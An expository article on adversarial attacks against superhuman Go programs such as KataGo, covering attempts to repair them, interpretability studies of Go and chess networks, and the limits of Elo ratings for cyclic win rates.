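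Wang and colleagues object that the altered positions are unrealistic. KataGo's network receives the last few moves as well as the board, so the added stones appear in its input as moves that the players have just made. One of the added stones looks like a pointless move by KataGo itself, and an attacker who could choose KataGo's moves could simply make it resign.

Lan and colleagues found that the move history affects the network's choices. In the example with the white group, the network chose the right move if its input showed a different last move. Averaging the network's policy over two orders of the recent moves reduced the share of games with an error from 84 to 58 per cent for one extra stone, and from 100 to 89 per cent for two. The errors therefore arise partly because the network relies too heavily on the last move. This reliance usually helps, because in real games the last move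 often shows where the next one is needed.

Lan and colleagues could not make a program enter these positions through normal play, whereas the cyclic adversary can do so with its rings. Later methods also search for bad positions directly. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one, MADRID, which needs no training and is not limited to one kind of program.

A person can sometimes find such a position without any search. Michael Dennis, a member of Wang's team, built one that prompted the project. Black has a row of separate groups and can always win by connecting them all and then capturing a large white group. Black joins two groups whenever White plays between them, and any other two when White plays elsewhere. This rule is easy for a person to follow, but one missed reply loses the game. When KataGo played both sides from this position, Black lost 40 per cent of the time.

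## Attempts to repair the weakness

Training a program on positions it plays badly can help show why it plays them badly. If a few examples fix the weakness permanently, the program probably just lacked experience of such positions. If the weakness returns when an opponent varies the attack slightly, the program has probably learned to handle the examples without learning the general idea behind them.

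The weakness in the flying dagger, the corner sequence that Shin Jin-seo chose in his second game, seems to come from a lack of experience with it. Early versions of KataGo played the sequence badly, and Tseng and colleagues report that adding positions from it to KataGo's training corrected this. When they trained their own Go program without those positions, it developed a similar weakness. The professional Ryan Li played the flying dagger against it and won, then lost a second game in which he had agreed to avoid the sequence.

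### KataGo's first patch

David Wu tried the same remedy against the cyclic attack. From December 2022, 0.08 per cent of KataGo's self-play games started from positions Wu had written by hand to resemble the attack. He later added rings online players had found, and the share rose to a few tenths of a per cent.

The original adversary soon won very few games. According to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the attack project's website, the KataGo network of May 2023 beat it in 1,882 of 2,000 games (94.1 per cent) without search. The unpatched network had lost every game it played against the adversary without search.

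The researchers then trained the adversary further against the patched network. It won 188 of 400 games (47 per cent) when KataGo used 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 when KataGo used 100,000. It still captured rings, but now built them at the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner. Someone who understood why a ring in the corner was in danger would need little or no further teaching to see the same danger at the side. Still, 47 per cent is only about half the adversary's earlier win rate, so some of what KataGo had learned carried over.

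### Three definitions of robustness

Even a well-repaired program will lose some games, so deciding whether a repair has worked requires a standard, and Tseng and colleagues propose three.

A program counts as "human-robust" if an ordinary human player could never rescue it. In this thought experiment, an observer who knows everything about the game can hand some of the program's decisions to a competent person. The program fails if that person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally do much better. Because the observer chooses when to hand over, the person doesn't have to guess when the program is about to go wrong. The word "intentionally" excludes lucky habits, such as the unnecessary moves with which beginners sometimes save a ring.

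Training-compute robustness is the cost of finding an attack. For a program $\pi$ that uses a fixed amount of computation per move, it can be written as

$$R_p(\pi) = \min\{\,C(\alpha) : \alpha \text{ beats } \pi \text{ in at least a share } 1-p \text{ of games}\,\}$$

where $C(\alpha)$ is the computation needed to train the adversary $\alpha$, which may not use more computation per move than $\pi$. An experiment can only give an upper limit, because a cheaper attack may exist. A copy of $\pi$ would win half its games against $\pi$, so for $p = 0.5$ the figure can't exceed the cost of training $\pi$ itself.

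The third standard, inference-compute robustness, is how quickly a program's results against an adversary improve as the program searches more. For comparison, the researchers played each program against a copy of itself that searched a fixed amount. A program that needs much more extra search to beat the adversary than to beat its copy is poor at correcting its own mistakes.

### More positions, and the gift attack

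By December 2023, KataGo had received 3.3 times as much training on ring positions as the May network. Tseng and colleagues trained two new adversaries against it. One was trained further from the adversary that had beaten the May network. It again won by capturing rings, taking 65 per cent of its games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 27 per cent when KataGo used 65,536.

The researchers started the other adversary from an early stage of the original adversary's training, before it had discovered the cyclic attack, to encourage it to find a different one. The new adversary won 91 per cent of its games against KataGo with 512 visits, although they estimate that this KataGo network is superhuman with only 64 visits. Training the adversary took 6 per cent as much computation as training KataGo.

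This "gift" attack depends on a rule called superko, which forbids a move that would recreate an earlier position of the whole board. KataGo adds a stone next to one of its own, and the adversary captures both. KataGo would normally capture one stone back, but that would return the board to its position before the gift, so the move is illegal. The adversary uses the extra turn to make a second eye and revive a dead group. In one game described in *Positional adversarial training*, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98 per cent by move 24. It let the adversary revive one group this way at move 344, then made the same mistake on the other side of the board at move 366 and lost the game as a result.

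A person could avoid the trap by not offering the stones, since offering them gains nothing even without the superko rule. KataGo had trained under superko rules, and its network receives an input that marks the moves those rules forbid. Wu found that older networks misjudge these positions too, so the patch against rings probably didn't cause the problem.

Search is a much better defence against the gift attack than against rings. The gift does its damage within a few moves, whereas the decisive mistake with rings can come long before the capture. The gift adversary's win rate falls steeply once KataGo uses more than about 1,000 visits. Pelrine, who had copied the original cyclic attack by hand, managed the gift attack only when KataGo used a single visit, and failed several times at 256 and 512 visits.

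In February 2024, Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. Against the May 2024 network, the ring adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65 to 3 per cent. The gift adversary, which had won 91 per cent of its games at 512 visits, lost all 200 games.

Tseng and colleagues then took the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network and trained it further against the May 2024 one. It learned to make a larger, oblong ring, and won 75 per cent of its games at 4,096 visits and 56 per cent at 65,536. This extra training took 293 GPU-days, each equal to one V100 graphics processor running for a day. They estimate that training the KataGo network took 41,511. Even including all the adversary's earlier training, the attack used 9 per cent as much computation as training the network it beat.

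Pelrine copied this attack too. He beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt. The attack that won 65 per cent of its games had been much harder for him to learn, and he needed more than 20 attempts to win with it against 512 visits. He succeeded when he made his final threat against the ring look like an ordinary, valuable capture elsewhere.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

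Wu kept the share of ring positions small because KataGo's main purpose is to play well in ordinary games. Tseng and colleagues gave robustness a higher priority. They trained the unpatched 2022 network with 18 per cent of its games against a frozen copy of the cyclic adversary and the rest against itself. Once the network's results stopped improving, they trained the adversary against it, and repeated both steps until they had nine repaired networks.

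Each network quickly learned to beat its current training adversary in more than 95 per cent of games at 256 visits, and it also beat the earlier ones. But it rarely reached 100 per cent, even though its opponent played very poor Go apart from the trap. The adversaries kept finding new rings, some with a large group inside and some with a small one, and the last adversary settled on a diamond of four stones. Tseng and colleagues judge that these differences hardly matter to a human player, who can save any of the rings by capturing the weak group inside it in time. They base this on the positions and don't report a trial with amateurs.

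The ninth network was tested against the existing adversary, which was trained for one more round, and against two other adversaries that had never played any of the intermediate networks. One of these two, the "atari" adversary, leaves many of its own stones open to immediate capture. The other, the "stalling" adversary, begins by passing several times. Both still win by capturing ring-shaped groups of stones.

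| Adversary | Training, as a share of the network's | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 | Wins at 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued for a ninth round | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| Atari | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
| Stalling | 9% | 91% | 5% | – |

The ninth-round adversary shows that the weakness survives at high levels of search, but it had the benefit of all the earlier rounds, which an outside attacker would not have. The other two adversaries are closer to what an outsider could do, and they almost stopped winning when the network searched more. This is the best result for any of the defences, but it may not last. The original adversary also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against large searches. The atari adversary's training had stalled when the researchers stopped it, and they could not tell whether it would have made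 a similar jump.

The ninth-round adversary also won 36 per cent of its games against KataGo's official network of December 2023 at 4,096 visits, without training against it. The two networks had learned from different collections of rings, but both misjudged the same new ones.

### Replacing the convolutional network

Another repair is to change the network's design. KataGo and the other open programs that lose to the cyclic attack all used convolutional networks. Each layer of such a network combines information from neighbouring points, so information about distant stones must pass through many layers. Wu had suggested that these networks learn a local method of judging whether a group is alive, which fails on large rings. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, can relate every part of the board directly to every other within a single layer.

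Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer transformer from self-play alone. They estimate that with 32,768 visits it plays as well as the best humans, and with 65,536 slightly better. It reached ninth place on the KGS server. It also played three games against professionals and won the two against Li.

The original cyclic adversary had never played against a transformer, but it won 2.5 per cent of its games against this one at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78 per cent at 65,536 visits. *Vision transformer* also reports that Pelrine used a ring to beat the program at the same number of visits. He thought it was the easiest of the repaired programs to beat.

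The adversary's extra training took 409 GPU-days, which is a lot compared with the 563 used to train the transformer it beat. But the transformer became vulnerable early in its training and showed no sign of becoming less vulnerable as it grew stronger.

The researchers tested whether the transformer's 16 layers are too few to follow a ring around a large board. They constructed a position on an 11 by 11 board in which Black is winning. With 512 visits, the transformer gave White a 79.9 per cent chance of winning on average. When they swapped one stone so that Black's group no longer formed a ring, the estimate fell to 1.7 per cent, which is about right. With 2,048 visits, the transformer also evaluated the original position correctly. The ring itself was evidently causing the error, and the distance across the board can't have been the main problem.

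Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution is not the cause, and they suspect self-play, because a program that only plays against itself may never explore such positions. Results from Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, complicate this account. They trained two small networks on a million games between strong human players. One was purely convolutional, and the other had three transformer blocks among its seven convolutional ones. Each played the original cyclic adversary 720 times from 24 openings that already contained a ring. The attack succeeded in 70.4 per cent of games against the purely convolutional network and 23.9 per cent against the one with transformer blocks.

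Neither network had learned from self-play, so self-play can't be the whole explanation. A simpler explanation is that rings are also rare in human games, and a network trained on few rings learns to judge them badly, whoever played the games. The mixed design clearly helped in this test, but the adversary was fixed, and Ju and colleagues did not train a new one against their network. KataGo's first patch had also worked well against a fixed adversary.

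### The cost of attack and defence

Stopping a known attack takes little compute. Training the defence took 282 GPU-days over the nine rounds, and one round took only eight. Training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times as much. But there may be far too many kinds of ring to cover one at a time, because a ring can vary in its size, its position, the group inside it and the stones around it, and these variations can combine. The defender could expect to cover them all if there were only a few dozen.

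It is less clear whether repairs make each new attack harder. Tseng and colleagues believe they do, and the failure of the atari and stalling adversaries at 4,096 visits supports this view. So do the lower win rates, since the original adversary won most of its games even against far larger searches. But the atari adversary won more than 60 per cent of its games against the ninth network at 256 visits after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original adversary did against the unpatched KataGo. And an attacker who starts from a published adversary may need very little new training, since the oblong ring took only 293 GPU-days.

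The nine rounds also weakened the network in ordinary play, though it was still far stronger than any human. The unpatched network won 66 per cent of its games against the repaired one when both used 4,096 visits, a difference of roughly 107 Elo points.

If Tseng and colleagues are right that an amateur could save the rings, none of the programs meets the standard of human robustness. The repaired programs also do poorly by the third standard, since extra search helps them much less against the strongest adversaries than against copies of themselves. They do better by that standard against the gift and atari attacks.

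Neither missing experience nor failure to learn the general idea fully explains the results. In the first four rounds, the repaired networks got steadily better against a ring adversary they had never played, which was trained to beat KataGo's December 2023 network. The ninth network lost only about 5 per cent of its games to it. So the training taught them something that applied to unfamiliar rings, but it was much narrower than the advice to count the liberties and capture the inner group first, which a person can apply to any ring.

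Tseng and colleagues suggest several ways to improve the defenses. Faster methods of finding attacks would let the defender train on many more of them. Training against a varied population of opponents might produce rings without anyone having to look for them. A program could also keep learning while under attack.

### KataGo's transformer networks

KataGo moved to transformers in mid-2026. Its release notes of 25 May, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), announced experimental support for training them, but the playing program could not run them yet. Later that summer KataGo released transformer networks that the program could play with, and by 15 September its training page described training with them as "fast and healthy". AI Sensei, a service that analyses people's Go games, switched to the strongest of these networks and reports "fewer misreads in complicated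 fights" with the same amount of search.

That report concerns ordinary games, in which threatened rings are very rare. No one seems to have published a test of the cyclic attack on the new networks, so it is unknown whether they still have the weakness. The transformer that lost 78 per cent of its games is a poor guide to them, because it was much weaker than KataGo and had never trained on ring positions. Finding out would require training a new adversary against a current network and then testing it at high levels of search. The old adversaries would not be enough, because the May 2024 network had already learned to beat the ones it had trained against.

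## What the networks compute

Repaired versions of KataGo learned to save many rings but still lost when an adversary built a slightly different one. To find out why, researchers can record the numbers inside a network as it computes an answer, or change those numbers and see how the answer changes. This is the most direct response-process evidence available. The evidence on the cyclic attack starts with an explanation from KataGo's creator that fits most of the known facts but that nobody has confirmed.

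### The liberty-counting hypothesis

David Wu, posting as lightvector, gave an explanation in the Go forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*. He believes the network's method for judging a group is roughly equivalent to starting at any stone, walking along the group in every direction, and adding up liberties or eyes until the group ends.

In later comments, Wu describes how a convolutional network, in which information travels only one point per layer, might count a group's liberties. Suppose a stone has one liberty of its own and receives a total of 3 from the stones to its east. The next layer adds the two and passes 4 to the west. If the group is a line, or branches without forming a loop, these totals stop at its ends and the network counts each liberty once.

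A running total of liberties has no endpoint on a ring of stones, so it can count the same liberties more than once. If the ring has six liberties, the total is correctly 6 after one lap, but 12 after two and 18 after three. Suppose the enemy stones around the ring have nine liberties, and each side is trying to fill the other's liberties first. The ring should lose this race, but a network that used the total of 18 would predict an easy win for it.

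Counting eyes twice could be worse than counting liberties twice. Groups with two eyes almost always survive, whatever surrounds them, so a network that counts one eye twice could judge a vulnerable group to be safe. An inflated liberty count has a less predictable effect, because a group with many liberties may still die. Wu made this point in a discussion of Du's *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023), a study of Leela Zero, and advised researchers to look at eyes first. He also doubts that networks count liberties literally, since strong players care about how many moves a capture would take. A group with two liberties may take three moves to capture if the opponent first has to make a preparatory move.

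To count liberties correctly, a network would need to keep track of which ones it had already included. Programmers make a similar mistake when they write code that follows links without marking the places it has visited, which works on branching structures but fails on loops. Wu thinks a simple running total is easier for a network to learn because it needs less memory.

He estimates that the simple method works on more than 99.9 per cent of the data from natural games. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are common, but a few layers are enough to cover the whole shape. Large rings in danger probably occur in fewer than one game in 1,000. In top professional play, a notable case occurs only every few years and usually makes the Go news. Even when the network overcounts, the group is often alive anyway.

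Training therefore does little to correct the error. In AlphaZero's training formula, the penalty for a completely wrong prediction of the result is 4, the square of the difference between −1 and +1. If one position in 1,000 contained such a ring and the network was completely wrong about each of them, the average penalty would rise by only 0.004. A network that rated every position as even would have an average penalty of 1.

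Wu said he was more than 70 per cent confident that this account is broadly right, but that he had no explicit evidence that the network uses a running total.

### Testing the hypothesis

Wu's experiments show that the ring itself matters. When he edited positions to break the ring but kept the inner group surrounded, KataGo's error disappeared. He also tested ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and MiniGo, another independent program of the same type, and all of them badly misjudged the rings in his test positions.

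Wang and colleagues looked for a difference in how KataGo processes rings and near-rings. They prepared pairs of positions that differed only in the location of a stone or the colour of one or two. The change completed or broke a ring but didn't affect which groups were alive or what the best next moves were. They ran both positions through the network without search and compared the activations, the numbers each layer produces.

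The clearest difference was in layer 26, which has 256 channels, each holding one number for every point on the board. In two or three channels, completing the ring changed the numbers across the whole board. The same channels stood out when the researchers compared the original network with one trained on ring positions, using the same position for both. The difference was weaker when the ring was alive. In a control pair, where the ring was already broken and moving the stone did not affect it, these channels showed nothing unusual.

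This shows that something in the network responds specifically to closed rings. It doesn't show that the network is counting anything, because another faulty method that was sensitive to rings could produce the same pattern. Wang and colleagues also found that training on rings had noticeably changed the activations by about layer 21, so the channels in layer 26 may not be the root cause. They suggest altering those channels to make KataGo more robust, but did not report trying it. If altering them made KataGo judge rings correctly, that would be much stronger evidence that they matter.

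Wu designed KataGo's network to receive a label for every stone whose group has one, two or three liberties. A ring with two liberties is therefore correctly labelled in the input, and the network could go wrong only by giving more weight to something else. This makes a miscount of liberties less plausible in the last moves before a capture, and an error about eyes, or about how many moves a capture would take, more plausible. The labels may also help explain why KataGo's estimate often drops sharply just before it loses the ring.

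The transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained also misjudged rings. This weakens the part of Wu's explanation that concerns convolution, because a transformer doesn't need to pass totals from neighbour to neighbour. Wu had written beforehand that he had no idea whether a transformer would do better. The result doesn't weaken the rest of his explanation, since any kind of network might learn a total that is easy to compute and wrong only on rare shapes.

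Ju and colleagues measured the misjudgement more directly, by training their two small networks to predict who would own each point at the end of the game. A confident wrong prediction has a squared error of 4, and always answering "undecided" gives an error of 1. On 24 games with rings, the mean squared error was 2.58 for the purely convolutional network and 1.07 for the one with transformer blocks, which was much better but still slightly worse than always answering "undecided".

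Researchers could test Wu's hypothesis by varying the size of the ring. A total moves at most one point per layer, so 60 layers would allow at most three laps of a ring of 20 stones and half as many of a ring of 40. If repeated counting causes the error in convolutional networks, the overcount should shrink as the ring grows, provided the number of real liberties stays the same.

### What probes can find

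The networks misjudge rings, but they also encode a good deal of knowledge that people would recognise. Researchers often look for this knowledge with a probe, a small separate program that they train to predict some fact about a position from the network's activations, while the network itself stays fixed. If the probe succeeds on new positions, the activations contain information about that fact.

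In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath and colleagues used probes to show that AlphaZero's chess network represents many human concepts, and to find where in the network each concept appeared and when it developed during training. They also looked for recurring patterns without specifying a concept, and found activations that matched possible diagonal moves. In the first layer these moves covered at most three squares, and later layers extended them. This is an example of the step-by-step passing of information that Wu describes, but a bishop's path ends at another piece or the edge of the board, so the calculation can't loop back to where it started.

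Researchers found the concepts that grandmasters later studied in AlphaZero's activations, but they could not interpret many other patterns there, especially in later layers. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) suggests one reason a network may be hard to interpret. It breaks KataGo's evaluation into the effects of combinations of stones. Only a small share of the possible combinations mattered, but most of those involved many stones at once, so a short list of them could describe KataGo's judgement accurately and still mean little to a Go player.

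Probes also show how much a network's design matters for long-range tactics. Ju and colleagues collected more than 1.6 million ladders, the zigzag chases, from human games. They froze each of their networks and trained a probe on it to predict whether the chased stones would escape. The probe was right 59 per cent of the time with the convolutional network and 80 per cent with the mixed one. Uncertain answers counted as wrong, so 59 per cent is better than it looks.

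Ju and colleagues also looked at the attention values in the mixed networks, which determine how strongly one point draws on information from another. In one Go position, the values highlighted white stones all over the board that would survive to the end of the game. In Hex, where players try to connect opposite sides of the board, they highlighted only the stones that formed Black's winning connection. The researchers selected these examples and did not change the attention values to test whether the moves depended on them.

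Finding information with a probe doesn't show that the network uses it. A ladder's outcome might be readable from the activations even if that information had no effect on the chosen move. The probe may also compute part of the answer itself, so researchers usually train the same probe on a network with random parameters for comparison.

### Changing the activations

An intervention tests whether a network uses a piece of information. The researcher runs the network on two positions that differ in one important detail, then copies some of the activations from the second run into the first. If the network then chooses a different move, the copied activations affected its choice.

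Du and colleagues used this approach to study how Leela Zero judges ladders. They chose Leela Zero because it receives only the stones' positions and whose turn it is, whereas KataGo's inputs already include the outcome of ladders. In a ladder, the stones being chased can escape if they run into a friendly stone on the far side of the board, so the network has to connect two distant places. Du reports that a very small part of the network was responsible for this judgement, and that one channel was by far the most important. This channel appears about as early as it could, given how far information can travel in the first layers.

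Leela Zero therefore seems to have special machinery for at least part of a ladder, but it may not be reliable. Wang and colleagues note that Go programs without built-in help sometimes misread ladders, even with thousands of visits per move. Wu also points to positions where Leela Zero fails to detect that a large group is one move from capture. He takes them as a sign that its network has learned layers of rules of thumb that almost always work.

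### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found something closer to a general method. They studied Leela's policy network without any tree search, so the network chose each move in a single pass through its 15 layers. The network is a transformer that keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can change the information about one square at a time.

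The researchers began with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker network did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about h4, even though the rook doesn't move there until White's next turn.

To test this, the researchers changed each puzzle slightly, for example by removing a piece. They chose changes that had a large effect on Leela's answer but little on the weaker network's. They then copied the activations for one square at a time from the changed puzzle into the original. At layer 10, doing this for the square of White's next move lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. For the most sensitive of the 61 squares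 not expected to matter in each puzzle, it lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

The network also has to carry this information back to the first move. Jenner and colleagues found one attention value in the twelfth layer that often links the square of the later move to the square of the first. Setting this value, one of about 1.5 million, to zero lowered the log odds of the first move by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of the puzzles. Other parts of the network link squares in patterns that resemble the moves of particular pieces. When the researchers stopped those parts from using information about where the later move would land, the log odds of the first move fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles they tested.

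A probe could predict the square of the player's next move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for the same probe on a random network. Leela therefore contains information about the future move, and the interventions show that its choice of the first move depends on that information. Together, these results make it hard to explain Leela's answers to these puzzles as mere recognition of familiar shapes.

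The puzzles are far from representative of chess, however. The researchers chose difficult puzzles with one best line, which Leela found. In 83 per cent of them, the opponent replies by moving to the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The results were weaker in the others. Jenner and colleagues also did not test whether Leela compares different lines. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that it does, and that it can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How it does so varies greatly between positions.

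### Correct moves that the last layer rejects

In later work on the same network, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They switched off what the later layers add and sent the result straight to the output. In thousands of puzzles, an intermediate layer chose the winning move but the final output did not. Nearly half of these "forgotten puzzles", as the paper calls them, end in checkmate.

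The look-ahead still seemed to work in these puzzles. Information about the later move was present, and removing the attention value that Jenner and colleagues had found made the correct first move less likely, as it had before. But 87 per cent of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68 per cent of cases the network played a quiet move instead. Most of the error arose in the last step of the last layer.

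Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safety. They measured how strongly each layer favoured moves that reduced the opponent's threats, then pushed the activations in the opposite direction just before the last layer. This recovered 71.7 per cent of a separate set of forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 more but failed 129 it had solved before. Pushing in random directions helped much less.

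The experiment shows that caution contributes to the failures, but it may exaggerate how much. Puzzles reward attacking play, so making a network more aggressive should help it solve them in general. In the same set of puzzles, the change recovered 62 per cent of the forgotten ones and also solved 34 per cent of those that no layer had solved. The difference is large, but the forgotten puzzles were probably closer to being solved already.

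The last layer discards some brilliant moves, but removing it would make the network much weaker overall. In a tournament between versions that stopped at different layers, the full network reached 2,268 Elo, while the version that stopped one layer earlier reached 1,670.

### How a sound method and a shortcut can coexist

A shortcut is a rule that gives the right answer on almost all the training examples but isn't the one people hoped the network would learn. A pupil who simplifies fractions by striking out matching digits is using a shortcut. A network can learn a shortcut alongside a sound method because training scores only its final answers. Training doesn't require the parts of the network to agree, or the sound method to override the shortcut whenever the two conflict.

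Suppose, with invented numbers, that look-ahead adds 3 to the score of a winning sacrifice and a general preference for safety subtracts 4. The sacrifice then scores −1, and the network chooses a quiet move that scores 0. If such conflicts are very rare in training and the preference for safety improves thousands of other choices, training will do little to weaken it. Sandmann and colleagues found that the search used in training would have put 93 per cent of its visits on the right move in the forgotten puzzles. Training on these positions would therefore have taught the network the right moves, but the positions had most likely never come up.

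The balance between methods can also change while the parameters stay the same. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) examines an eight-layer chess network with an adjustable Elo setting. For knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, the parts of the network that most influence the output are in deeper layers at higher settings.

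In Leela's forgotten puzzles, one part of the network has the correct answer but another part outweighs it. If Wu is right, KataGo's trouble with rings is different, because its counting method works for lines and branches but fails when they close into a loop, and no other part of the network has a better count to correct it.

This difference could also explain why search helps more with the forgotten puzzles than against the cyclic attack. In 97 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, Leela's value network rated the position after the correct move higher, so a search that tries the move will usually identify it as good. Sandmann and colleagues found that the full program solved these puzzles when it searched enough. In the cyclic attack, KataGo's value network is wrong as well, so more search helps little until it extends far enough ahead to reach the capture.

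When Wu added ring positions to KataGo's training, he spent hours making contrasting examples by hand, in which the same group had different numbers of liberties or eyes. Without these contrasts, a network could replace its old shortcut with a new one, such as treating every large ring as dead. Within two months, KataGo's predictions had changed dramatically in many of these positions, although some kinds of ring were harder to learn.

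## What ratings and game theory say about "superhuman"

KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and novices beat the adversary. Ratings can't represent this cycle, because each player gets a single number and the higher-rated player is always expected to win. Claims that a program is "superhuman" usually rest on such ratings.

### How Elo ratings work

Arpad Elo devised the best-known rating system for chess. It predicts the share of points that player A will score against player B from the difference between their ratings:

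$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_b - R_a)/400}}$$

Players with equal ratings should score 0.5 each, and a player 400 points ahead should score about 0.91. After each game, A's rating changes by $k(S - E)$, where $S$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss and $E$ is A's expected score. B's rating changes by the opposite amount. With $k = 20$, A gains about 2 points for beating someone 400 points below and loses about 18 for losing to them. A rating that is too high or too low therefore tends to move toward its correct value.

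The formula assumes that if the odds are 10 to 1 that A beats B and 10 to 1 that B beats C, they are 100 to 1 that A beats C. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, point out that this is stricter than transitivity, which only requires A to be the favourite against C. They show that Elo can rank players in the wrong order even when there is no circle. Suppose, with invented figures, that Ann beats both Ben and Cal 55 per cent of the time, and Ben beats Cal 99 per cent of the time. Ann is the favourite against both, but if every pair plays equally often, Elo rates Ben about 89 points above her because he beats Cal much more often than she does.

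### Three players in a circle

In this illustrative example, the adversary beats KataGo 97 per cent of the time, KataGo beats an amateur 99 per cent of the time, and the amateur beats the adversary 95 per cent of the time. The first win rate is close to what Wang and colleagues measured. A win rate of $p$ corresponds to a rating gap of $400 \log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$, so the first two results imply gaps of about 604 and 798 points. The adversary should then be 1,402 points above the amateur and lose to him about once in 3,200 games, but in the example it loses 19 games out of 20.

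If each pair plays equally often, the best-fitting ratings are those that correctly predict each player's total score. In one game against each opponent, the adversary scores 0.97 + 0.05 = 1.02 points on average, KataGo 0.03 + 0.99 = 1.02, and the amateur 0.01 + 0.95 = 0.96. The adversary and KataGo therefore get the same rating, and the amateur's is 14 points lower. These ratings predict that no player will score more than 52 per cent against another, but in every pairing one player scores at least 95 per cent.

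The ratings also depend on who plays whom. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, prove that if the true win rates don't fit Elo's assumption, at least two schedules of games lead to different final ratings. Their proof uses schedules in which some pairs never meet. In the example, leaving out one pair at a time gives:

| Pair that never meets | Final ratings |
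|---|---|
| Adversary and amateur | Adversary 604 above KataGo, KataGo 798 above amateur |
| Adversary and KataGo | KataGo 798 above amateur, amateur 512 above adversary |
| KataGo and amateur | Amateur 512 above adversary, adversary 604 above KataGo |

Any of the three can come first, even if nobody's play changes. Hamilton and colleagues also prove that each fixed schedule has exactly one set of final ratings, as long as it links all the players. The system therefore always produces ratings for such a schedule, even when no single scale can describe the results.

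A statistician with the full results could detect the problem. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, separate such results into a linear part, which ratings can express, and a cyclic part, which they can't. On a consistent scale, the gaps around any circle of players add up to zero. Here they add up to 604 + 798 + 512 = 1,914 points, an average of 638 per pair, and the linear part accounts for a gap of at most 160 points between any two players. With Bertrand and colleagues' method, two numbers per player could reproduce all three results exactly. Neither method helps if the adversary's games are missing from the data.

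Players can beat one another in a circle even when each plays consistently. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) gives an example with three judges. One ranks three options in the order a, b, c; another ranks them b, c, a; and the last ranks them c, a, b. Each judge is consistent, but a majority prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a. A game of Go also depends on several abilities. KataGo is better than the amateur at almost all of them. It is worse at judging large rings, but only the adversary regularly makes the game depend on one.

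### How KataGo came to count as superhuman

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman from about 128 visits per move by linking the ratings of several programs. They start with ELF OpenGo, which used 80,000 visits per move and won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players. They assume that it would win at least 90 per cent of its games against the strongest human, who was rated 3,845, so they rate it at 4,245 or more. They then add up the rating differences between programs to get about 4,500 for KataGo with 512 visits. They state that this method assumes transitivity, and that 20 straight wins are compatible with a true win rate as low as 83 per cent.

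Such chains can be unreliable. For the AlphaZero replica that Timbers and colleagues attacked, the same method gave a rating of 3,174 when the chain started from GnuGo, an old and much weaker program. Starting from Pachi, another weak program, it gave 3,419 or 3,813, depending on how strong they assumed Pachi to be. KataGo's lead over the best humans is larger than errors of this size at 512 visits, but may not be at 128. Shin Jin-seo's view in 2026 that games without a handicap were still too hard for him also suggests a large lead.

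The chain of comparisons gives the adversary far too high a rating. In a reply to *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a member of Wang's team noted that the adversary wins 3.5 per cent of its games against ELF OpenGo. A player who did that well against the top-ranked human would have a rating of about 3,245, among the best 250 in the world. ELF OpenGo is stronger than any human, so by this reasoning the adversary should be at least that good, yet the team member, a weak amateur, had beaten the adversary himself.

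### Average strength and worst-case strength

A rating summarises average results, so it depends on how often each kind of opponent appears. If a share $w_j$ of a program's games is against opponent $j$, and it beats that opponent with probability $P_j$, then

$$\text{average} = \sum_j w_j P_j \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{worst case} = \min_j P_j$$

Suppose KataGo plays 999 amateurs and one adversary, with the same illustrative win rates as before. Its average win rate is 0.999 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.03, or 98.9 per cent, compared with 99.0 per cent against amateurs alone. The difference is about 16 Elo points, and detecting it reliably from the overall score would take more than 80,000 games. In the worst case, when it faces the adversary, KataGo wins only 3 per cent of games. If half its opponents learned the attack, its average win rate would fall to 51 per cent.

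Exploitability measures a player's worst case against all possible opponents, including those nobody has found. Timbers and colleagues define it as how far a player's worst possible results fall short of perfect play. Nobody knows the result of perfect play in Go, but exploitability can be defined without it because one side's gain is the other's loss, so the perfect-play values for the two colours cancel out. Exploitability is therefore the best possible opponents' average result against the player across the two colours.

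In the example, the adversary wins 97 per cent of games and loses 3 per cent, so KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.94 out of 1. KataGo beats the amateur 99 per cent of the time, so the amateur's exploitability is at least 0.98. By this measure the two are almost equally bad. Timbers and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, though the first is obviously the better player.

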